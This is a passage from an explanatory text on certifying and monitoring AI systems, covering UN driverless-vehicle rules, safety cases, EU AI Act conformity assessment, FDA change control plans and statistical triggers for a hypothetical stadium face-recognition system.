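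If the certification body refuses to certify a system, it must give reasons, and the company can appeal. Under ISO/IEC 17065, people who were not involved in the original work must decide the appeal or approve the outcome. The AI Act also requires a procedure for appealing notified bodies' decisions. An appeal can help if the body misread a report, but the company can't use it to make up for evidence it never collected.

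### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are switched on. Such a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules combine several kinds of evidence to assess, for example, whether a driverless taxi will stop for pedestrians.

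The manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers everything from development to the years after sale, with internal and external audits. An auditor can find out whether an engineer who notices the taxi braking late in the rain has the authority to hold back the next software release. A driving test can't show this, because the next release doesn't exist yet.

Simulation can repeat a dangerous situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, thousands of times without hurting anybody. But if the simulated road has too much grip, the taxi will stop too quickly in every run, however many there are. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulations are credible. An amendment in *ADS* (2026), on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, requires it to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

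On a test track, engineers can measure how real brakes work on a wet surface and use the results to check the simulator, but they can only stage situations they have thought of. Road trials also expose the car to situations nobody thought of, such as a pedestrian in a costume crossing against the lights, but the most dangerous ones may not occur for years.

Under the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. They may base these on the manufacturer's safety claims and test the system inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions it was designed for. Such tests are harder to prepare for than a published list. If the vehicle collides with something during these tests or the manufacturer's road trials, the manufacturer would have to find the cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval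 how it had dealt with the problem. The draft doesn't require accredited test laboratories, so assessors have to judge for themselves how far to trust a result.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems, and each vehicle must record driving data. A thousand taxis that each drive 200 km a day cover 73 million km in a year, far more than a trial could. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants companies to report the distance driven as well as the crashes. Both figures are needed, because five crashes in 100,000 km would be alarming but five in 10 million km might not be.

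Near misses provide evidence sooner than crashes. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research that used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. The recordings are of human drivers, so the measure may work less well for automated ones, which can make different mistakes.

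The public is at risk while this evidence accumulates. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) studied the EU's 2022 approval rules, which also rely on monitoring after sale, and concluded that they never resolve the uncertainty before approval and so make the public subjects of an experiment that continues on the road. The criticism is fair, although no amount of testing beforehand could remove all the uncertainty. An authority can at least limit the experiment by first approving use only on a few streets or at low speeds.

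### Who approves the vehicle

The UN forum adopted the same technical requirements in two forms. One is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it and recognise one another's approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the regulation. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* doesn't apply to this regulation.

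The other form, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries without such approvals. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each participating country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency mostly intervenes afterwards. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, the manufacturer's safety argument could become a documentation exercise.

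Mutual recognition makes the competence of the authority that grants an approval very important. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also cover countries that merely accept an approval, and the British representative answered that they cover only the authority that grants it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Not every country therefore has to employ machine learning experts, but one weak authority could let an unsafe taxi into many countries. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October the European Commission proposed harmonising the audits of safety management systems and the recognition of their certificates.

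Under the European Union's rules for automated vehicles, either the approval authority or its technical service carries out the assessment. An authority that carries out the assessment itself should have different staff make the final decision, as a private certifier would have to.

### Building a safety case and attacking it

The manufacturer brings its evidence together in a safety case, an argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024), a safety case consists of claims, evidence, and reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claims. The manufacturer divides each claim into smaller ones until it can support each of those directly with evidence.

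Suppose the manufacturer claims that its taxi, at up to 30 km/h, always stops for a pedestrian who steps out at least 15 metres ahead.

| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The taxi stops within 15 m from 30 km/h |
| First smaller claim | It starts braking within 0.5 seconds |
| Evidence | 200 track tests with a dummy pedestrian |
| Second smaller claim | It slows down by at least 6 metres per second every second |
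| Evidence | Brake measurements on the same track |
| Argument | Reaction distance plus braking distance is less than 15 m |

At 30 km/h, the taxi travels 8.33 metres per second, so the argument is:

stopping distance = 8.33 × 0.5 + 8.33² / (2 × 6) ≈ 4.2 + 5.8 = 10 m

This leaves 5 metres to spare, and the case looks convincing. An assessor should now try to break it.

If the taxi was tested on a dry track, its brakes may be only half as effective on wet leaves. The braking distance would then double to 11.6 metres, and the taxi would need 15.7 metres to stop.

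The next step is to check the reasoning. If 0.5 seconds is the average of the 200 tests, the taxi sometimes takes longer. A reaction time of 1.2 seconds would bring the stopping distance to 15.8 metres, even on a dry road. The manufacturer needs to know how often such delays happen, as well as the average.

Finally, the assessor can ask whether the claim is the right one. It does not cover a child who steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, so the taxi would hit the child even if the safety case were flawless. The manufacturer needs another claim, for example that the taxi slows down beside parked vehicles.

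The manufacturer can answer by changing the taxi, its evidence or its claim. If the taxi slows to 20 km/h on slippery roads, it stops in about 8 metres even with the weaker brakes. The authority could make this lower speed a condition of approval, but the manufacturer would also have to show that the taxi can detect a slippery road.

"End-to-end" driving systems make this kind of argument harder because, as Japan pointed out in October, they use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. Testers can't easily check these steps separately to tell whether the model failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and did not brake. The assessor has to rely more on how the whole vehicle behaves, and engineers may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

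### Why not just set a pass mark?

The UN rules do not set the stopping distance themselves. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as a Japanese representative explained in a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. By contrast, US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective.

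The best argument for safety cases is that they can handle designs nobody expected. Fixed rules tend to be written for the technology of their time. The UN forum had to amend about 90 of its regulations so they would work for automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. A safety case lets one manufacturer rely on cameras and another on laser sensors, provided each can show its vehicle is safe.

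The drawback is that a manufacturer can win approval with a persuasive document. In 2006, a British air force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for this type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading the reports.

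A pass mark would have been harder to get around by argument, and assessors need less skill to apply one. Two laboratories should mostly agree on whether a taxi stopped within 15 metres, even if they disagree about whether an argument is convincing. However, a manufacturer can tune its vehicle to the test and neglect everything else.

The two approaches work best together. An authority could set a stopping distance that every taxi must achieve, and still require a safety case for situations the test doesn't cover. The UN rules are currently too vague in places. In September, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack a matching assessment provision, as well as assessment provisions that match no requirement. Assessors in different countries will probably fill such gaps differently.

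### When the documents looked better than the system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* shows how much an assessor can miss by reading only documents. It examines a system that chooses what happens next in an interactive film by classifying a viewer's face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. The researchers had first assessed the system largely from its documentation. They then rebuilt the model and tested it.

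The documentation mainly reported accuracy, which was about 54% for the rebuilt model. Testing showed that the model gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27%, when an even split across the four emotions would give 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, just below the maximum for four options of ln 4, or about 1.39. The model was therefore often right but had almost no preference between the answers, so a small change in the picture might easily have changed its choice.

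The researchers then built a larger model, added photographs and labelled them by sex, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that the new model met the Fraunhofer catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

An independent reviewer would probably have asked more questions. The old model's 54% accuracy was already below the 60% minimum, so the documents did show a problem. Its low confidence may also have come partly from its training method, which ignored the size of the model's outputs, although confidence normally depends on that size. If the new model's two figures cover the same photographs, it is instead overconfident, at 79% confidence and 68% accuracy. Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from testing the two models on different photographs.

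The fairness result is harder to accept. Accuracy was about 70% for white people and 62% for African Americans, a difference the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70 it was only 46%. The researchers did not fix this because they found no more training photographs and older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. A certification body could have required the operator to exclude viewers over 70, or at least to warn them. But the researchers were assessing their own system, so no outsider could impose such a condition.

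### Trying out an outside assessment

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process for outsiders to assess AI systems. The assessors first work out who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. They examine data, models and test results, and interview the people involved, who can include managers, developers, users and those the system affects. They then compare their findings with a table of good practices and write a report with recommendations.

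The team tried the process on two tools, one that labels business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. It also interviewed six people with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. The results suggest that the process is usable in different organisations and can find problems specific to each system, but that assessors need to adapt it to the organisation and choose the right time for it.

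This evidence is encouraging but early. Kim and colleagues ran both trials of their own process, six experts is a very small sample, and nobody compared the results with those of another method. They acknowledge that only larger and longer studies could establish the process's long-term effect, and they don't claim to have shown that better procedures cause better results.

Their process aims to improve a system, which is close to the consultancy that certification bodies may not offer their clients. A company could therefore use such a process to prepare, then apply to a different organisation for the certificate.

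### Two difficult decisions about the stadium

Suppose the stadium system passes its accuracy test, with three false alarms among 7,750 innocent visitors. The auditors then find that 20 visitors complained last season about being wrongly stopped. Staff answered six of the complaints and didn't tell the engineers about any of them.

Under Annex VII, the notified body should not issue the certificate yet, because the quality management system has to meet the requirements too. Complaints are one of the few ways the company can discover false alarms after the test, but nobody there is using them. They may also cast doubt on the test. If 15 of the 20 complaints came from evening matches but few of the test visitors arrived in the evening, the reviewer should send the test back as well.

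The company could answer the other 14 visitors, send every new complaint to an engineer and ask the auditors to return after two months of matches. The auditors should then check what happened to real complaints as well as the new procedure. If the software hasn't changed and the complaints show no pattern, the laboratory doesn't have to repeat its test. In a voluntary scheme that covers only accuracy, the company could get its certificate immediately, but it should state that nobody approved the complaint handling.

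Now suppose that the company handles complaints well and passes the whole audit, but only 400 of the 7,750 test visitors were women over 60. The system flagged none of them. For a sample this small, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

The system may be excellent for older women, or it may flag them at a rate more than seven times the 0.1% limit. The good audit makes the company more likely to notice a problem eventually, but by then stewards would have stopped the women.

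If the company claims to meet the limit for every group, the body has to refuse that claim for now. The company can test another 2,595 older women, for a total of 2,995, and pass if the system flags none of them. This extension is fair because the first 400 produced no false alarm for the company to explain. The body can't limit the certificate to other visitors instead, as it might with daytime matches, because older women use the same gates as everyone else.

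The company might appeal and argue that it had claimed only an average of 0.1% for all visitors. If that is what the two sides agreed, it has a point, because a certification body should not invent a requirement after seeing the results. But the people hearing the appeal would also have to consider the AI Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and that seems clearly appropriate at a stadium gate.

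## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

Suppose the company tests its software on the extra older women, passes and gets its certificate in June. By December it has retrained the software, the list of banned people has grown, and most visitors arrive after dark. The certificate's claims may no longer be true.

### What can make a certificate untrue

| What changes | Example at the stadium | Who probably knows first |
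|---|---|---|
| The model | The company retrains the matcher on new photographs | The company |
| A supplier's model | A supplier replaces the component that finds faces in the picture | The supplier |
| Settings | An engineer lowers the match threshold | The engineer |
| Tools and connections | The operator connects the alerts to gates that lock automatically | The operator |
| The use | The operator also scans recordings from the car park | The operator |
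| The users | New stewards treat every alert as proof | The operator |
| The data | Winter evenings are darker, and visitors wear scarves | Perhaps nobody |

The company controls only some of these changes. If it builds on a supplier's model, it should pay for a fixed version and have a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before replacing it. Gradual changes in the data, known as drift, are the easiest to miss, because the error rate can rise without anyone changing the software.

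### How the AI Act treats changes

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The amended text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change made after sale that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The rule applies even if the provider sells no more copies and only the current operator keeps using the system.

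A new layout for the steward's screen would probably not count, but a lower match threshold probably would, because it increases false alarms. Retraining is harder to classify because the company can't know whether the change affects compliance until it has tested the new model. If the operator makes the substantial modification, for example by connecting the alerts to locking gates, the act generally treats the operator as the new provider, with all of a provider's duties.

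Drift does not fit the definition, since nobody has modified the system. A certificate can therefore become untrue without any event that requires a new assessment.

The act also allows for changes planned in advance. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined beforehand and described in the technical documentation. The definition of a substantial modification similarly allows for planned updates to software that does not learn by itself, but neither provision specifies how precise the plan must be. A notified body should reject a plan to "improve the model regularly" that gives no further detail, because it could cover almost any change.

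For other changes that could affect compliance, the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

### Checks during the life of a certificate

Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III, such as face recognition, and five for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew it for up to the same period after a reassessment. If the evidence for some AI systems goes out of date within months, the checks between assessments are very important.

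Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The stadium company needs the operator's help with this because it is the stewards who find out whether an alert was wrong. Its contract should specify which figures the operator sends back after each match.

Point 5 of Annex VII covers the notified body's own audits and retests but sets no interval for either. An auditor who visits once a year should ask for the monitoring figures as well as the procedure for collecting them.

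Self-assessed systems have much less protection. No notified body takes part, so there is no certificate that could expire or be suspended. If a company retrains its hiring software, it decides for itself whether the modification is substantial and, if so, repeats its own assessment. The company must still monitor the software and keep its declaration of conformity up to date. The authorities can intervene, but they first have to learn that something is wrong. An expiry date for self-assessments would at least force companies to re-examine their systems.

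### Approving changes in advance: the American model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed system. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without asking again. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

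The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe three parts of a plan:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists specific changes that it can test, and says whether software or people will make them and whether every device will get the same update.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, it sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and how it will release the update, monitor it and go back to the old version if necessary.
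- **Impact assessment.** It analyses the benefits and risks, including bias, of each change alone and of all the changes together.

Suppose a hospital monitor raises too many false alarms. The manufacturer could plan to retrain it on data from more patients and release the new model only if it raises fewer false alarms than the old one and misses no more emergencies than the old one did. The test data should generally come from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and the manufacturer must keep the test data away from the engineers who train the model.

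The manufacturer needs a new submission if it wants the monitor to predict emergencies as well, because that is a new claim. It will probably also need one to release a planned update that fails its acceptance criteria, and it needs one for most changes to the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

Another rule limits how far devices can drift from what the FDA reviewed. Manufacturers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device had a change plan, they must compare the new device with the older one as it was before the planned changes. They can use the updated version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

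Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, describes a study that found authorised plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for. The study used FDA databases, so some plans may contain more than the public record shows. The researchers call the low use a missed opportunity but could not identify the barriers. Some manufacturers may not want to update their models often.

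The approach is spreading. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has published guidance on such plans for all kinds of software, assuming the intended use stays the same. Australia's regulator has issued draft guidance. Regulation of generative AI is less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it, including how to monitor them after sale. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that the agency wants to draft guidance on generative AI in the coming fiscal year and finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

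### Certifying versions, plans or processes

The most cautious alternative is to certify every version. If the stadium company releases an update each month and tests each on 19,450 visitors, it needs more than 233,000 test visitors a year. Even if every version has a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, about two of the 12 will fail by chance. Certification also delays each update, which can do harm when the update fixes a security flaw.

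Certifying only the update process is much cheaper and works however fast the system changes, but the certificate would not support any claim about how often the current version flags innocent people.

A change plan is a compromise between the two. An outsider approves the tests and acceptance criteria, and the company then applies them to each version. The plan works only for foreseeable changes, and it relies on the company to report its results honestly.

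The company should compare each new version with the fixed limit and with the version that the notified body first certified. If the plan only required each version to be no more than 10% worse than the one before, the false-alarm rate after 12 updates could be 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times as high. A system that started at 0.04% would then be at about 0.13%, above the limit, although every update had passed. The company also needs fresh photographs for each test.

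For the stadium, a plan could reasonably cover retraining for the same task and new cameras that meet a minimum specification. Using the system to lock gates, or giving it a much longer list, should require a new assessment. An independent laboratory could also repeat the company's tests on a few randomly chosen versions, which would cost far less than certifying every version.

### Telling chance from deterioration

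A system exactly at the 0.1% limit would average 40 false alarms among 40,000 innocent visitors, but it would not produce 40 at every match. If the false alarms are independent, their standard deviation is:

√(40,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 6.3

Such a system would produce between 28 and 53 false alarms in about 96% of matches. A single match with 45 false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the system has exceeded the limit.

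The company should also compare the system's results with its past results. Suppose the system has averaged 20 false alarms a match, a rate of 0.05%. A match with 35 would still be within the limit, but an unchanged system would produce that many only about once in 670 matches. Something has probably changed, and the company can look for it before the system exceeds the limit.

It should choose its triggers in advance and not set them too low. If it investigated whenever there were 28 or more false alarms, an unchanged system would have about a 74% chance of causing at least one needless investigation in a season of 25 matches. With a trigger of 35, the chance is below 4%. A reasonable set might be:

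| False alarms | Chance if the rate is still 0.05% | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer in one match | 0.2% | Checks whether somebody has raised the match threshold |
| 35 or more in one match | 0.15% | Investigates the list, cameras and settings |
| 130 or more in a block of five matches | 0.2% | Orders a new laboratory test |
| 60 or more in one match | Practically zero | Switches off the alerts and tells the notified body |

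If the false alarm rate doubles to 0.1%, the system has about an 81% chance of reaching 35 false alarms at the next match. If the rate rises to 0.07%, that chance is only 11%, but the chance of 130 or more false alarms over five matches is about 81%. The last trigger, 60 false alarms in one match, is for sudden failures. Even a system at the limit would reach it only about once in 500 matches, so it is reasonable to go back to stewards with photographs until somebody finds the cause.

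A low count can be bad news too, because a higher match threshold reduces false alarms by letting more banned people through.

These probabilities assume that errors are independent, but often they aren't. A season-ticket holder who resembles a banned man may set off an alert at every match, and one dirty camera can cause a dozen false alarms in an evening. Counts will probably vary more than the formula predicts, so the company should adjust the triggers after its first season. It should also check whether the list has grown before blaming the software.

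The total can hide a problem in one group. If a tenth of the visitors are women over 60, a rate of 0.05% means about two false alarms among them at each match. Six false alarms at one match could still be due to chance, but over ten matches the company would expect about 20, and 60 would be very hard to attribute to chance.

Some events should trigger action without statistical analysis. The company should retest the system after any change outside its plan, and the operator should stop using the system if it finds that the installed software is not the certified version.

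### Why missed matches are harder to monitor

Stewards check everyone the system flags, so they can count the false alarms, but nobody checks the visitors it lets through. If the share of banned people the system finds drops from 90% to 50%, the stewards will see fewer correct alerts, but that would also happen if fewer banned people came.

The company can therefore repeat the trial in which volunteers on the list walk through the gates. With 20 volunteers, a system that still catches 90% of them on average will catch 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A system that now catches half will do so about 98% of the time. But if the catch rate has fallen to 80%, the system will still catch 15 or more about four times in five, and a single trial will miss the change, so the company has to repeat the trial and pool the results.

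Volunteers also make the task too easy if they look straight at the camera. Some should wear hats or scarves, as a banned visitor might. The operator should report every banned person whom stewards or the police find inside, although these cases can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many others got in.

Hiring software has the same problem in reverse. An employer can see how well its hires perform, but it rarely learns which rejected applicants would have done well.

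### Incident reports, registers and suspension

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner in the most serious cases. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Wrongly stopping one visitor probably doesn't qualify, but a finding that the system flags one ethnic group eight times as often as others might, if it amounts to unlawful discrimination. Companies should act before a serious incident occurs, because many small errors can reveal the same fault earlier.

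Before selling a system for most of the uses in Annex III, the provider must register it in an EU database. The entry gives the number and expiry date of any certificate from a notified body. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system, so a city that owned the stadium would have to register, but a private football club would not. For police systems, the entry is in a section closed to the public and leaves out the certificate details.

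If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the company fixes the problem by the body's deadline. The response must be proportionate. For example, if the software fails only after dark, the body might restrict the certificate to daytime matches.

The notified body must report a suspension to its notifying authority and to the other notified bodies, but Article 45 does not require it to tell the public. A certificate could be suspended two years before its expiry date without the stadium operator knowing, so the operator's contract should require the company to report any suspension immediately.

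Suspending a certificate doesn't switch off the cameras either. The act has separate measures for the system itself, which market surveillance authorities can order. A withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall requires systems already in use to be returned, taken out of service or disabled.

### When a notified body loses its designation

A certificate can also run into trouble because of the body that issued it. Article 36 sets out what happens.

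| What happens to the body | How long its certificates stay valid | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| It stops this work by choice | Up to nine months after it stops | Another notified body accepts responsibility in writing and must fully reassess the systems before issuing new certificates |
| An authority suspends or restricts its designation | During the suspension or restriction | The authority confirms within a month that there is no risk and sets a timetable for a remedy; or the body issues no relevant certificates meanwhile and a capable body keeps monitoring the existing ones |
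| An authority withdraws its designation | Nine months, with possible extensions of three months at a time, up to 12 months in total | The authority in the provider's country confirms that there is no risk; another notified body takes over immediately and finishes its assessment within 12 months |

The notifying authority must still require the body to suspend or withdraw, within a reasonable time, any certificates it should not have issued. A body that loses all or part of its designation has 10 days to inform its customers, and the authority must make sure that somebody keeps its files.

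The transitional periods are sensible, since an assessor's breach of the rules does not make a good system dangerous. But they depend on another body being able to take new customers. If none can, the stadium company could lose its certificate even though its software works as well as before. It can reduce this risk by keeping its own complete test reports, monitoring figures and change records, so that a new assessor does not have to start from nothing.
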